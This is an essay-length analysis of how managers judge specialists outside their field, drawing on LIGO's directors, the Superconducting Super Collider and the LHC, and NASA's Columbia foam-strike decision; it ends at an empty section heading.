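Vogt was a good judge of other people's projects. Los Alamos, the national laboratory where Sanders worked, considered him a star of its oversight committee, and Sanders's colleagues there could not understand why Vogt had lost the LIGO job. That job required him not just to advise, as he did on the committee, but to choose and then work with the people who had lost the argument.

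### Three moves away from particle physics

Of Sanders's several changes of field, the move to LIGO let him keep the most of his old knowledge. LIGO was a large instrument full of vacuum pipe and electronics, and physicists ran it, so he could use both technical referred expertise and referred discrimination. He still depended on other people in areas that particle physicists know well. He said LIGO would often have got into trouble over the welding of its long vacuum tubes without its engineers and quality specialists, some of them from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory.

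Sanders was not a sure judge of particle physics either, despite his career in it. In the early 1970s his doctoral supervisor, Samuel Ting, invited him to join an experiment at Brookhaven. Sanders turned it down as "the same old thing", and the experiment won Ting a Nobel Prize. According to Sanders's interviewer, Barish had left work at the Stanford accelerator because it bored him, and that work also won a Nobel Prize. Sanders put his own case down partly to luck and wasn't convinced he had judged badly. At LIGO he mostly had to predict whether a machine would work, which is easier than predicting which experiment will matter.

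Sanders ran the Thirty Meter Telescope project from its start in 2004 until the beginning of 2021, according to Caltech's *Gary Sanders Retires from Managing Thirty Meter Telescope*. He had already spent ten years at LIGO and could draw on that experience as well. The telescope's design calls for a main mirror made of hundreds of segments that a control system must keep aligned, and he had watched LIGO's engineers struggle with mirrors that disturbed one another. He still had to learn the astronomers' language, and some of them had reason to be wary of someone from LIGO. *Trading Zones Revisited* reports that they resented LIGO calling itself an observatory when they considered it a physics experiment.

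Trouble from outside the project has stopped the telescope. The chosen site was Mauna Kea, a dormant volcano in Hawaii. Scienceline's *Bridging science and culture with the Thirty Meter Telescope* (2011) reported that the summit is sacred to Hawaiians and that a dispute over its telescopes had lasted about forty years, and gave a hopeful account of recent efforts to calm it. Site Selection's *Seeking First Light* reported the project on hold until a contested case hearing ended, amid questions about spiritual practices, a native insect and the sound of the wind. In 2015 protesters opposed the start of construction. That April Sandra Faber, an astronomer in California, emailed colleagues urging them to sign a petition for the telescope. Two days later, in *TMT petition*, Faber (2015) apologized for the language she had used about the protesters.

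The telescope is still unbuilt in 2026. Sanders considered moving it to La Palma, in the Canary Islands. In *With the TMT on La Palma we could do marvelous astronomy*, an interview with the islands' astrophysics institute (IAC), he hoped to restart construction in April 2018. In 2025 the National Science Foundation backed a rival, the Giant Magellan Telescope, in its budget request for 2026 and committed no further money to the TMT. Spain then offered up to €400 million to bring the project to La Palma.

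Referred expertise covers little of this. Collins and colleagues divide public decisions about technology into a technical phase, where people earn a say through knowledge, and a political phase, where they earn it by having a stake. One of their examples is the Brent Spar, an oil installation that campaigners prevented from being sunk at sea. All sides eventually agreed that sinking it would have done less ecological harm. Collins and colleagues nevertheless thought keeping the sea pure was a legitimate political aim that technical arguments could not counter. An objection to building on a sacred summit is similar, and knowing when to discount a physicist's sales pitch gives a manager no basis for discounting it.

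The choice of La Palma was partly technical. The site is lower than Mauna Kea, and Sanders had to weigh what astronomers told him about how much the lower altitude would limit their observations. Referred expertise helps with this kind of question, but answering it correctly would not have gotten him a permit or the money.

The first of Sanders's three moves was the biggest, because it took him out of physics. He returned to Los Alamos in December 1993, after Congress cancelled the Super Collider, just as news came out that wartime experimenters had injected people with plutonium. The laboratory's director told him he was good at organizing people, gave him doctors, physiologists, ethicists and records specialists, and asked him to find out what Los Alamos had done during the Second World War. Sanders led this group of twenty-five for eight months. "I don't know anything about biology," he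 said in 1998, "but we organized this thing".

By this account the director chose him for general management. Most technical referred expertise was unavailable to him. A particle physicist knows how plutonium gives off radiation, but not what a dose does to the body or what a doctor in 1945 should have known about it, and eight months among doctors is a short time to learn their language. Referred discrimination was more likely to carry over, since he could notice an expert who claimed too much, though this assumes doctors and ethicists exaggerate in the way physicists do. Sanders did not mention having to settle a medical question himself, and perhaps he never had to. If the doctors settled the medicine among themselves, he led specialists without judging their work, which is easier than directing LIGO.

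### An argument about a prototype

In 2000 Collins recorded a heated argument he had with Barish about LIGO. He cut the annotated transcript from his book *Gravity's Shadow* for length and later put it online, and Collins and Evans reprinted part of it. The transcript is a rare chance to compare how a fluent outsider and a manager with referred expertise approached the same technical question.

They disagreed about whether the 40-meter prototype had taught LIGO's builders enough about noise. Collins drew his argument from Robert Spero, one of the scientists who had left. Spero maintained that nobody could build the big detectors with confidence without more fundamental research on noise.

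Barish answered that LIGO could get the extra sensitivity it needed from its longer arms. A gravitational wave changes a length in proportion to that length, so it moves the mirrors in a four-kilometer arm a hundred times as far as those in the prototype's 40-meter arm. The prototype could already sense a movement of about 10⁻¹⁹ meters, a billionth of the width of an atom. If LIGO could sense equally small movements, it would be a hundred times more sensitive to waves than the prototype, which was all the design required. He thought unknown noise might amount to a factor of two but not a factor of twenty.

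Collins asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, in which an extra mirror sends escaping light back into the instrument to strengthen the beam. It had not, but LIGO would have to, because photons arrive in slightly irregular numbers and a detector needs a great many of them for the irregularity to average out. LIGO was therefore more than a longer copy of the prototype. Collins asked whether the new arrangement might add noise of its own, and Barish said "of course".

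But Barish called this technical noise, which depends on how well a team handles the light, as opposed to fundamental noise, which comes from the physics of the instrument. "Technical noise is boring, it's hard work," he said, and the prototype's team had not been very good at it. Collins replied that Vogt had said unexpected noise appeared every time the team changed the arrangement. Barish called that technical noise too.

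By this point both men expected surprises, but they disagreed about whether hard work would be enough to deal with them. Collins's fluency had let him find the weak point in Barish's argument, and he was proud of this. In a note to his readers he challenged them to guess his next question, and told those who couldn't that they had less interactional expertise than he did. But he could not tell from the language alone how such surprises usually end. A physicist who has built several instruments has seen some of them malfunction and seen what it took to fix them. This is probably the main thing Barish knew that Collins did not, although Barish's experience with particle detectors could have misled him about an interferometer.

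Barish was right about the central point. The detectors reached their design sensitivity, so no unknown fundamental noise prevented this. But they reached it years late, which suggests Spero and Vogt were right to take the other kind of noise seriously.

Collins gave another explanation of the difference in *Gravity's Shadow*, writing that Barish would act on his judgment and had to take responsibility for it, while nothing depended on what Collins thought. Collins and Evans call this a sociological reason, not an epistemological one. It explains why Barish should decide, but leaves open whether he knew more. That seems incomplete, because Caltech would not have chosen a sociologist fluent in the language of physics to lead the project and expected the responsibility to give him good judgment. Sanders recalled that Barish told the National Science Foundation he could not lead LIGO until he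 believed in it, so Barish, at least, wanted to form a judgment before he took responsibility.

Collins later tried to work out some principles of gravitational-wave data analysis for himself. He got into another heated argument with the physicists, and he and Evans now describe the attempt as futile and perhaps misguided. He had gone beyond questioning the specialists and was trying to do part of their work.

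### Who should referee the paper?

The Physics World reviewer who would rather have a gravitational-wave paper refereed by a physicist from another field than by a fluent sociologist also had an explanation for the disagreement. Sociologists study interactions, such as meetings, emails and review panels, so they are liable to overstate how much these matter. Scientists also spend time reading, calculating and trying to get equipment to work.

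The two papers that revisited the theory in 2015 and 2016 do not mention his review, but they contain material for a reply. Collins and Evans hold that nobody could review papers or grant applications without interactional expertise. Ordinary referees have it because everyone who does the work of a field also learns its language. The physicist from another field does not, and this matters when a paper looks sound but specialists know it isn't. Other physicists had rejected Joseph Weber's early claims to have detected gravitational waves. In 1996 he published a paper that linked the claimed detections to bursts of gamma rays. Gravitational-wave physicists ignored it, but an outsider who found it in a journal would have had no way to know that.

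Collins and Evans also mention Peter Duesberg and Kary Mullis, two prominent scientists who influenced South African president Thabo Mbeki's decision not to distribute antiretroviral drugs to pregnant women. Both were wrong about HIV despite their scientific careers, and Collins and Evans consider their expertise outdated.

All this shows that the reviewer's physicist could go badly wrong, but not that the sociologist would do better. If the mistake were in a calculation, the sociologist would almost certainly do worse. Neither side in this exchange tested the two kinds of referee by giving them the same papers, some with known faults. The physicist would probably catch more errors in the mathematics and the instruments, and the sociologist would more often notice that a paper relied on results nobody in the field believed. A director who has done research elsewhere and then spent years among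 the specialists should be able to do some of both.

### Ambassadors and emigrants

People other than directors also carry expertise from one science to another. *Trading Zones Revisited* classifies the ways groups with different technical languages work together. In one of these, a group sends a few members to spend time in the other field, and they come back able to represent its thinking. Gravitational-wave physicists did this with astronomers, who they hoped would point telescopes at the source of any wave the physicists detected. In December 2016 one physicist emailed colleagues that the astronomers would prefer too many alerts to too few.

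The referred expertise model describes people who move permanently to another field, such as the astrophysicists who joined the gravitational-wave project. Unlike an ambassador, who learns what he needs while visiting the other field, a referred expert has learned it before he moves.

Barish and Sanders fit this model only in part. Like the astrophysicists who joined LIGO, they had learned their trade before they moved and picked up the new field's language afterwards. But LIGO took in the astrophysicists because it needed astrophysics, and they could say what their old colleagues would think. Barish and Sanders were useful because they had run large instruments, not because LIGO needed particle physics as such or wanted Sanders to report what particle physicists would think.

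A director's position is closer to that of the manager in multidisciplinary work, the least hopeful of the models, where several fields each deliver a piece of a project without understanding the others. According to *Trading Zones Revisited*, the manager who has to see how the pieces fit needs remarkable abilities and at least interactional expertise in every discipline, and the approach hardly ever works. Sanders's radiation inquiry involved at least four professions, and he started without the language of any of them. Either the standard is too strict or his specialists understood one another well enough without him.

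The paper's advice about hiring is easier to follow. When a project can't specify in advance what it needs from another field, it does better to bring someone in than to buy a service. Collins's group at Cardiff paid a software firm to write the program for its Turing-style tests, and expected the programmers to adapt as they came to understand the research. The firm did what the contract specified and charged extra for changes. The group then employed its own programmer, who became part of the team. Barish had done the same with lasers when he made three outside groups part of LIGO.

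### How much two interviews can support

Cardiff's repository lists 41 citations of the 2007 paper by Collins and Sanders, compared with the more than 2,300 that Collins and Evans claim for work on interactional expertise. Still, it was the only reference Collins and Evans gave in 2015 when they wrote that it was "soon understood" that managers of technical projects rely on interactional expertise. The paper's two interviews are thin support for treating that claim as settled.

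Two interviews can show that some directors think about their work in this way. Directors are best placed to explain how they reach a decision, although their explanations can change, as Barish's did over the laser, but they are poor judges of whether the specialists respected them. At LIGO, the twenty or so people who left were among those best able to answer that, and Collins evidently knew Spero's views well enough to argue them to Barish. A study of a director's authority needs the specialists' testimony as well as the director's.

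Sanders was one of the paper's subjects and also co-wrote it. He knew the job from the inside and could correct a sociologist who misread it. But he helped choose the terms in which the paper explains how directors succeed, and it is harder for an interviewer to press a subject on awkward points when the subject is a co-author.

The Physics World reviewer of the 2007 book objected that Collins and Evans generalized from a single case study, though a very thorough one. The American Scientist reviewer (2008) thought they paid too little attention to particular organizations and cited Collins's own publications too often. The paper with Sanders does look at particular organizations, but one of them is LIGO again.

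The choice of directors to interview matters more than the number. On paper, Vogt had both kinds of expertise that the theory credits for a director's success, but he lost the project. An interview with him would have been a harder test of the theory than any interview with Sanders.

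## The Super Collider and the Large Hadron Collider

Barish and Sanders came to LIGO from the Superconducting Super Collider in Texas, which Congress cancelled in October 1993, after the government had spent about $2 billion on it. Physicists started the project but ended up sharing control with managers and engineers from the defense industry. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, then built a smaller machine of the same type, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), and one accelerator physicist led its construction throughout. The projects differed in so many ways that we can learn more about how well a manager's expertise transfers from the events inside each one than from their outcomes.

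A proton collider sends two beams of protons in opposite directions around a ring-shaped tunnel and makes them collide inside detectors, which record the particles that fly out. At high energies, the magnets that steer the beams have to be superconducting, which means their coils carry current without resistance. This only works near absolute zero, so the ring also needs an enormous refrigeration system. In *A bridge too far*, the historian Michael Riordan (2016) gives a collision energy of 40 TeV (trillion electronvolts) and a ring 87 kilometers around for the Super Collider, compared with 14 TeV and 27 kilometers for the LHC.

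### The rising estimate

In 1983, when the Department of Energy decided to pursue the Super Collider, people in the field mentioned costs between $1 billion and $3 billion. Roy Schwitters, who became the laboratory's director, recalled in *Roy Schwitters*, two American Institute of Physics interviews from 1997 and 1998, that the physicists who designed the machine raised a crude figure from $3.3 billion to $4.4 billion. This covered the accelerator and its tunnels but not salaries. The 1989 budget was $5.9 billion, which was the same $4.4 billion with inflation and the detectors added.

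Late in 1989 the laboratory found that it needed roughly $2 billion more to make the design less risky. By July 1992 the estimate was $8.25 billion, according to *Implementation of the Super Collider's Cost and Schedule Control System* (1992), a report by the General Accounting Office, which audits federal spending for Congress. Time's *The 2 Billion Hole*, written after the cancellation, put the last estimate at $11 billion.

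Part of this growth came from including more items in the estimate. But Schwitters also described strong pressure to keep the early numbers low. He had chaired a group that estimated the cost of the detectors, and the published figures were lower than the ones he sent in. He was not surprised when the total rose, because people forget things in early budgets and further accounting only adds to them.

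### Who held which post

Maury Tigner, an accelerator physicist from Cornell, led the design group in Berkeley, California. In January 1989 the Department of Energy hired Universities Research Association (URA), the consortium of universities that ran Fermilab, to manage the project for nine years. It also accepted URA's choice of Schwitters as director, as Physics Today's *DOE Picks Texas for 'Gippertron' Amid Political and Managerial Collisions* reported that February. Schwitters, a Harvard physicist who had led one of the detectors at Fermilab, was an experimenter, whereas Tigner built accelerators. The two sides discussed making Tigner deputy director or project manager, but he went back to Cornell. Riordan thinks Tigner might have been the best choice for project manager. Physics Today's *Tunnel Visions*, a review of the book Riordan and two colleagues wrote about the project, counts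 the poor handover from Tigner's group among the project's serious problems.

Schwitters recruited Helen Edwards to run the accelerator work. She had led the construction of Fermilab's superconducting ring, the Tevatron. But in Riordan's judgment, the Super Collider had only acting or ineffectual project managers until 1992. One of them was Doug Pewitt, who had served on the White House science staff.

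In *Building the Superconducting Super Collider, 1989-1993*, Riordan explains that outsiders were brought in because of the project's scale. The project was about ten times bigger than any earlier accelerator, and its construction work, magnets and detectors each cost more than $1 billion. Nobody in physics had managed anything like it, so URA and the department turned to companies and individuals who had worked on military projects. Thomas Bush, one of these recruits, ran the magnet division. The engineering companies EG&G and Sverdrup worked with URA.

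James Watkins, the energy secretary, had been the highest-ranking officer in the US Navy. He had little confidence in his own department's ability to oversee large projects, and late in 1990 he made Edward Siskin general manager to take control away from the physicists. In 1992 John Rees, an accelerator physicist from the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center (SLAC), became the Super Collider's last project manager.

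### A spreadsheet and a magnet

Physicists and defense managers argued most about a cost-and-schedule control system. Such a system compares the work a contractor has finished with the money it has spent and with the original plan. If a contractor has spent half its budget and finished a third of the work, the whole job will cost one and a half times the budget unless something changes. The Defense Department required these systems on its large projects, but the Super Collider began without one.

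Physicists were used to a different check. Sanders had gone through a "Temple review", named after the Department of Energy official who led such reviews, for a $40 million neutrino experiment. Five or ten experts spent three or four days with the team, studied its plans and made their own estimate if they disagreed with the team's. They left his figure unchanged. This kind of review works well before construction for judging whether a team understands what it is about to build, but it cannot show a manager two years later that a tunneling contractor is falling behind.

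Pewitt tried to introduce a control system at the laboratory. In April 1992 GAO told Congress that the Department of Energy still had no integrated way of monitoring cost and schedule, and the department replied that the auditors had relied on work from 1990. But in February 1993 GAO reported in *Super Collider Is Over Budget and Behind Schedule* that the system was still not fully working, and the auditors did not expect it to be until July or later. Their own analysis of the main subcontractors showed overspending and delay. Riordan writes that Rees and Siskin together eventually got the system running, but by then many in Congress thought the project was out of control.

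The defense managers were right about this. The physicists had no substitute for the system, and its absence gave the project's opponents in Congress an easy argument.

The most expensive technical decision was how wide to make the magnets' aperture, the opening through which the beam travels. Protons circle the ring for hours, and the magnetic field is less even near the coils, where it can push stray protons farther off course until they hit the wall. A wider aperture gives the beam more room in an even field but makes the magnets more expensive. Computer simulations convinced Schwitters that the laboratory had to widen it. He also wanted to avoid a long struggle to get the accelerator working once it was built. The redesign raised the cost estimate, which led Watkins to tighten his control.

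Wolfgang Panofsky, the founding director of SLAC, suggested reducing the energy to 35 TeV to save hundreds of millions of dollars. Nearly everyone else insisted on 40 TeV, to be certain of finding the Higgs boson or whatever else gives particles their mass, and an advisory panel of physicists unanimously supported them in 1990. So the largest increase in cost came from physicists' decisions within their own field, before Siskin arrived. Schwitters, though, had made his career in detectors and was now judging accelerator magnets, a smaller change of field than Siskin's.

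Schwitters recalled that Bush and Edwards had a poor relationship, and that industrial and scientific styles of management conflicted in the magnet program. He did not blame these problems on a single disputed magnet that Bush or Edwards had got wrong.

### Managers from farther away

Some of the defense managers' expertise transferred to the Super Collider better than the rest. Cost control is general management, and it worked there as it did elsewhere. Their suspicion of the estimates is better described as referred discrimination. Watkins could suspect the estimates without knowing how a magnet works, because anyone who has bought weapons has met contractors who bid low to win approval and ask for more later. Schwitters himself said the early figures had been under this kind of pressure.

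Technical referred expertise was harder to apply. John Nonte, in *Systems Engineering at the Superconducting Super Collider (One Year Later)*, described methods the laboratory adopted, including a fixed baseline of costs, dates and main physics parameters, and formal control of any change to it. These controls protect a project from endless tinkering, but they depend on engineers knowing which changes matter, and a manager new to accelerators has to learn this from the people who build them. A physicist might request a wider aperture out of perfectionism or because the machine would not work without it.

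Watkins made this learning harder. According to *The Superconducting Super Collider* (Thomas, 2025), a guide to AIP's interviews about the project, James Decker recalled problems that arose because Watkins bypassed the department's Office of Energy Research, which normally oversaw such projects. Decker was then the office's deputy director. Its staff had dealt with physicists for years and could have told a newcomer which objections to take seriously.

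The newcomers also had trouble with legitimacy. Riordan writes that the presence of military-industrial engineers in senior posts discouraged established physicists from moving to Texas. That fits Collins and Evans's expectation that managers without a background in a related science would have less authority over specialists. But many senior physicists were also reluctant to move because they considered the Dallas area an intellectual backwater and would have had to uproot their families.

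Some defense engineers had experience building unfamiliar things. Aaron Shenhar and Dov Dvir's classification of projects puts the Apollo program in its most uncertain class, for projects that have to invent their technology as they go. Particle colliders fall into this class or the one below it. When the United States built its first intercontinental missile, the Atlas, an influential committee recommended a new management organization staffed by the most technically capable scientists. So the physicists' demand that people who understood the science should run the Super Collider had a precedent in defense. Defense work includes both barracks and missiles, so whether Siskin and Bush had worked on projects as uncertain as the Super Collider matters more than whether they came from defense.

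### How CERN organized the work

The LHC's project leader, Lyn Evans, had worked on proton colliders for decades, so he was working much closer to his own field than Siskin or Bush. He was still responsible for magnets, refrigeration and much else that no single person could master. Riordan's account and David Eggleton's *The Limitations of the Conceptual Framework of the Heterogeneous Engineer for Leadership* (2018) both describe an organization that gave Evans reliable people to ask and kept some questions from reaching him, but neither describes how he judged a particular magnet or refrigeration plant.

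Riordan, Hoddeson and Kolb emphasize that CERN's engineers ultimately reported to physicists, who were going to use the machine and so could best decide what to give up when something went wrong. CERN had also built one machine after another on the same site, and its accelerator builders had worked together for years. Eggleton adds that CERN had the technical competence itself, which is unusual for the client of a very large project. The client for an airport or railway generally sets the goals and hires companies that know how to meet them. CERN could step into a supplier's manufacturing to correct faulty parts before they damaged the machine. When a supplier told Evans that a magnet was sound, he could have his own staff check.

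Institutions outside CERN were mostly responsible for the detectors. One of Eggleton's interviewees estimated that CERN controlled 80 percent of the money for the collider and outside institutions 20 percent, with the proportions reversed for the CMS detector. The collider had an ordinary hierarchy, while the big detector collaborations each chose a spokesperson, who had to persuade the member groups. ATLAS elected its spokesperson for a two-year term. Another interviewee attributed the difference to the technology, because the collider fails if any part of it fails, whereas a detector can work with some parts below standard. A third said that ATLAS kept innovating until the last minute, while CERN put great effort into the collider's design and then handed it to industry to manufacture.

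This made building the LHC look rather like a military project, with a hierarchy, a settled design and industrial contractors. Eggleton concluded that building accelerators resembles other very large projects more than scientists like to admit. CERN's physicists used many of the methods that Siskin and Bush had favored, but the person who imposed them at CERN understood the machine.

Leaders who come from a field still make mistakes about it. Robert Wilson, Fermilab's founder, got involved in small technical details of the Tevatron, and colleagues had to correct some of his ideas. One interviewee recalled that Wilson cut the money for magnets and just wanted his 1 TeV, and that it was lucky Edwards insisted on correction coils, small extra windings that cancel errors in the main field. Wilson sometimes listened to people like Edwards. A director who knows more than the average specialist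 can do more damage with a bad idea, because fewer people will feel able to object.

The LHC was late and over budget too. Its estimated cost rose from 2.8 billion Swiss francs in 1996 to more than 4.3 billion in 2009, an increase of over 50 percent. The Super Collider's estimate rose by about 40 percent between the 1989 budget and the summer of 1992, though the two sums are calculated differently. Counting labor and equipment from other countries, the LHC's total cost approached $10 billion. In September 2008 dozens of its magnets quenched, suddenly losing their superconductivity and heating up, and the repairs caused a long delay.

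CERN handled its worst budget crisis, in 2001, through its Council, where the science ministries of the member states normally decide by consensus. The scientists kept control of the project. Neither Riordan nor Eggleton names the outside experts who checked the technical case for Evans's machine for the Council. In the United States the corresponding body was Congress. The Super Collider had to win its funding there every year, and Schwitters had to testify under oath about cost overruns before an investigations subcommittee.

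### A new site, unstable votes and foreign money

Many physicists thought the Super Collider should have gone to Fermilab, where it could have used existing buildings, machines and staff. The Department of Energy estimated the savings at $495 million to $1.03 billion. Riordan and his coauthors, who included the cost of assembling a staff, put the extra cost of building in Texas at about $2 billion. Fermilab's staff could also have turned to other work whenever Congress cut a year's budget.

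The managers' backgrounds were also partly a result of choosing Texas, so they are hard to count as a separate cause. The new laboratory had to hire hundreds of people quickly. Few senior physicists would move there, and defense engineers were looking for work as the Cold War ended. If the project had gone to Fermilab, the conflict between the two cultures would have been milder and might never have started.

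Schwitters defended the open competition. He suspected that a collider at Fermilab would never have gotten started, and would have received only small pieces of funding until it died. Riordan and colleagues concede that no administration could simply have given one laboratory a project worth more than $5 billion. But they think a smaller machine, of 20 TeV or less, could have gone to Fermilab, survived the budget cuts and found the Higgs boson long before the LHC did.

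The House voted 331 to 92 to proceed with the Super Collider in 1989, but voted 282 to 143 to end it in 1993. By then the Cold War was over, cutting the deficit was popular, and many members of Congress had lost interest once Texas won the site. Physicists from other specialties publicly attacked the cost. At CERN, their counterparts could press their ministries through the Council before it approved the LHC.

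In December 2019, CERN Courier asked Barish how the Super Collider had helped him at LIGO. He said it helped "with the political part, not the technical part". His earlier projects had been very hard, he said, but none had enormous problems completely outside his control. A manager can apply this lesson in any field, and it concerns funders more than specialists. Barish had worked on a detector, so he may have had less to learn from the troubles with the collider's magnets. Sanders drew a similar lesson. He said the laboratory, the department and Congress had never fully supported what they had decided to do, and he resolved not to join another project whose original consensus was unlikely to last.

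The third difference was foreign money. CERN's Council approved the LHC only after the laboratory had found contributors outside Europe, including Japan, Russia and the United States. The Reagan administration had promoted the Super Collider as a way to restore American leadership, which made it awkward to ask other countries to pay. Early in 1993 officials drafted a letter for President Clinton asking Japan for $1 billion. His advisers objected that it might make him seem to care more about the collider than about Japanese aid to Russia, and he never sent it.

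The project had already lost some foreign partners in an earlier dispute. In 1990 Samuel Ting, Sanders's former supervisor, proposed a $750 million detector and promised to raise the extra money from Russia, China and several European countries. The government capped the detector at $500 million, whoever paid, because it feared having to finish the work if a partner backed out. Sanders thought Ting could probably have raised the money. Ting and Schwitters could not agree, and Ting left. Several European groups left with him, though some later returned. Sanders and two young physicists redesigned the detector to fit the limit.

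Riordan has given these explanations different weights. In his talk on project management he argued that the lack of a strong project manager was an important factor in the project's end. In 2016 he concluded that the machine was too large and expensive for one country, and said he had become convinced of this only in 2014, when he saw the documents about Japan. If his 2016 conclusion is right, even a manager like Lyn Evans would probably have failed in Texas.

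### Should the project manager be a scientist?

Eggleton's study is the most direct evidence on this question. He interviewed fifteen people at CERN and fifteen at Fermilab, from group leaders to directors, and all of them regarded technical competence as the basis of a leader's authority. One said that "authority needs ability." Management skill mattered most for the middle ranks and toward the end of a project, when the big technical problems were solved.

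Nearly all of these interviewees had risen in laboratories run by scientists, and Eggleton found some of them through the others' recommendations, so it would have been surprising if they had said that an outsider could do the job. Their views are good evidence of whom specialists will respect, but much weaker evidence of whether technically competent leaders make better decisions. The term "technical competence" also leaves open how close a leader's expertise must be to the work being managed. One interviewee said that a leader should choose people whose abilities complement his own, which implies that he has gaps.

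Riordan argues that the users of a machine make the best tradeoffs, but users also want the best machine they can get. This may be why so few physicists supported Panofsky when he proposed a cheaper one. Users know what a few TeV are worth, which Siskin could not have judged, but the managers who understand the science best may also be the least willing to cut it.

A comparison of the two projects cannot show how much the managers' backgrounds mattered, because the site, the politics and the money also differed. Comparing the Super Collider before and after its internal changes is slightly better, because the site and the funders stayed the same.

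Physicists at first ran the Super Collider without an effective project manager, and the cost estimate climbed. After Watkins sent Siskin, outsiders and physicists fought over control. Then Rees, who knew accelerators, joined Siskin, who knew how to run very large projects, and Riordan considers this the project's best-managed period. Siskin later maintained that the project was stable by the time Congress ended it, and George Brown, who chaired the House Science Committee, said the charges of bad management had never persuaded him. But GAO was still reporting overspending in 1993. AIP reported that Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary, Watkins's successor, decided that year to keep URA for the science and find it help with the construction. Her plan would have divided the two kinds of work that Rees and Siskin had begun to combine, but Congress cancelled the project before anyone could see whether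 either arrangement would succeed.

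## The Columbia accident: advice from the wrong neighbouring field

Barish had years at LIGO to find out whether lessons from an old cyclotron applied to a new detector, but in January 2003 NASA's managers had sixteen days to decide whether a piece of foam had damaged the Space Shuttle Columbia. They relied on an engineer who knew the Shuttle's heat-shield tiles, and he told them that any damage would be minor. Columbia broke up on February 1 as it re-entered the atmosphere, and its crew died.

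The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) traces the decision through e-mails, logs and meeting transcripts. Most of this evidence dates from the flight, so it records what people thought before they knew the outcome.

### A ramp made of foam

The Shuttle took off attached to a large tank of liquid hydrogen and liquid oxygen, which are so cold that ice would form on a bare tank. Lockheed Martin, which made the tank, covered it in foam insulation to prevent this. Technicians shaped some of the thicker pieces by hand, including a ramp at the "bipod", the fitting that joined the front of the Shuttle to the tank.

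NASA's original specifications ruled out any debris that could endanger the crew, and the heat shield only had to withstand impacts below 0.006 foot-pounds. (A foot-pound is the energy it takes to lift a pound by a foot.) But debris hit Columbia on the first Shuttle flight in 1981, and NASA had to replace more than 300 tiles. Foam kept coming off on later flights, including from the left bipod ramp on about one flight in ten. Before the accident, every Shuttle hit by foam landed safely, and engineers and managers came to treat the damage as a repair job between flights.

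In October 2002 a piece of the foam ramp hit one of Atlantis's booster rockets. NASA had classed every earlier loss it knew of from this ramp as an anomaly, which meant somebody had to resolve it before the next launch. This time managers only asked for a study, and they let two more flights, the second of them Columbia's, go ahead before it was due. At the review before the first of these flights, the manager of the tank project argued that foam had not caused dangerous damage in 112 flights.

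Columbia lifted off on January 16. About 82 seconds later, foam from the ramp broke away and hit the left wing. Light foam slows abruptly in air while the Shuttle keeps accelerating, so the wing ran into it at about 500 miles per hour. The Board estimated the piece's volume at roughly 1,200 cubic inches. At the density the engineers assumed, it weighed about 1.7 pounds and had more than 12,000 foot-pounds of energy at that speed. A glancing blow delivers only part of that energy, but even a small part was far more than the specification allowed for.

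The wing had two kinds of heat shield. Tiles covered the underside, and parts of them were soft enough to mark with a thumbnail. Hard panels of reinforced carbon-carbon, a composite of carbon fibers in carbon, formed the front edge, where the heat was worst. The first analysis of the launch film put the impact on the underside near the front edge, so the foam could have hit either material.

### The tile expert

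Linda Ham chaired the Mission Management Team, which made the main decisions during the flight. NASA's rules called for the team to meet every day, but it met five times in sixteen days. Ham was also helping to prepare the next launch.

The specialist Ham and other managers trusted was Calvin Schomburg, an engineer at the Johnson Space Center in Houston with close connections to Shuttle management. On January 21 he e-mailed colleagues that the strike "should not be a problem". The same day, Ham and two other senior managers cited conversations in which he had told them that any tile damage would only need repairs after landing, and that they did not need photographs of the wing.

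Managers called him an expert on the "Thermal Protection System", NASA's name for the whole heat shield, including both the tiles and the carbon panels. The Board found that he was not an expert on the carbon panels. Neither he nor the managers distinguished carefully between the two materials, so nobody asked whether his expertise covered both.

Schomburg's e-mails support this finding. On January 22 Ham asked whether foam was too light to do dangerous damage. Schomburg answered, in an e-mail to another manager, that it was not. He wrote that a big enough piece could strip away enough tile for a hole to burn through the Shuttle, at perhaps 200 to 400 of the 23,000 tile locations on its underside. But pieces of this size had hit Shuttles two or three times before and gouged two or three tiles, and he expected the same again. He gave a reasoned answer about tiles but did not mention carbon.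 Lambert Austin, who headed the office that dealt with how the Shuttle's parts affected one another, did list the carbon panels among the most critical areas, but he then told Ham that Schomburg could give her a much better rundown.

The managers might have heard the same thing from the right specialist, though. On January 17, before anyone had done any analysis, a manager at United Space Alliance, the contractor that ran most Shuttle operations, wrote that the carbon was "extremely resilient". He added that Mike Gordon, the manager responsible for the carbon panels, agreed that the piece looked too small to be a serious threat. Gordon was in the right field, but in the 1984 debris tests on carbon panels, engineers had used cylinders of ice less than an inch thick and under four inches long, because they considered ice the only realistic danger. Specialists in carbon panels could learn very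 little from those tests about a block of foam the size of a large cooler.

### A model outside its range

Engineers from NASA, Boeing and United Space Alliance formed a Debris Assessment Team to work out the damage. They used a formula called Crater, which predicts how deep a piece of debris will dig into a tile:

p = 0.0195 × (L/d)^0.45 × d × ρ^0.27 × (V − V*)^(2/3) ÷ (S^(1/4) × T^(1/6))

Here p is the depth, L and d are the length and diameter of the piece, and ρ is its density. V is the part of its speed that points straight into the tile, and V* is the speed it needs to break the tile's coating. S and T are the tile's strength and density. Engineers had adapted the formula from one for tiny meteoroids and checked it by firing small projectiles at tiles.

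If a piece doubles in every dimension, L/d stays the same and the predicted depth doubles. The formula predicts this at any size, including sizes nobody has tested. The tests had covered pieces of up to three cubic inches, and the foam that hit Columbia had about 400 times that volume. Engineers took its diameter to be six inches, three times the formula's upper limit, but its speed, density and proportions were within the limits. The tests had also used single tiles, whereas a large block can hit several at once. Nobody had tested larger pieces because engineers did not believe that any could hit a Shuttle.

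The Boeing engineer who ran Crater that weekend had used it only twice before and had reservations about using it for such a large piece. Boeing had just moved this work from Huntington Beach, California, to Houston, and the engineer did not consult the more experienced analysts in Huntington Beach.

Crater predicted damage deeper than the tile itself, which meant that the foam would have exposed the aluminum beneath. The team discounted this for two reasons. One was that the formula ignored a denser layer at the bottom of each tile. This reason had some physical basis, though no test had shown whether the layer would stop a piece this large. The other was that Crater had overestimated the damage in tests. This reason was much weaker, because those tests used small pieces and the engineers had no evidence that Crater would still overestimate the damage from a piece 400 times the size.

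The team reasoned in the same way about the carbon panels. A similar formula, based on the ice tests, predicted that debris would penetrate the carbon at angles above 15 degrees. In one of the team's scenarios the foam hit at 21 degrees, but the engineers concluded that it would not get through because foam is less dense than ice. Some of them were uncomfortable with this, but nobody analysed the carbon further. Both formulas were unreliable for debris of this size, and each time the team adjusted the prediction only towards less damage.

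### What the managers heard

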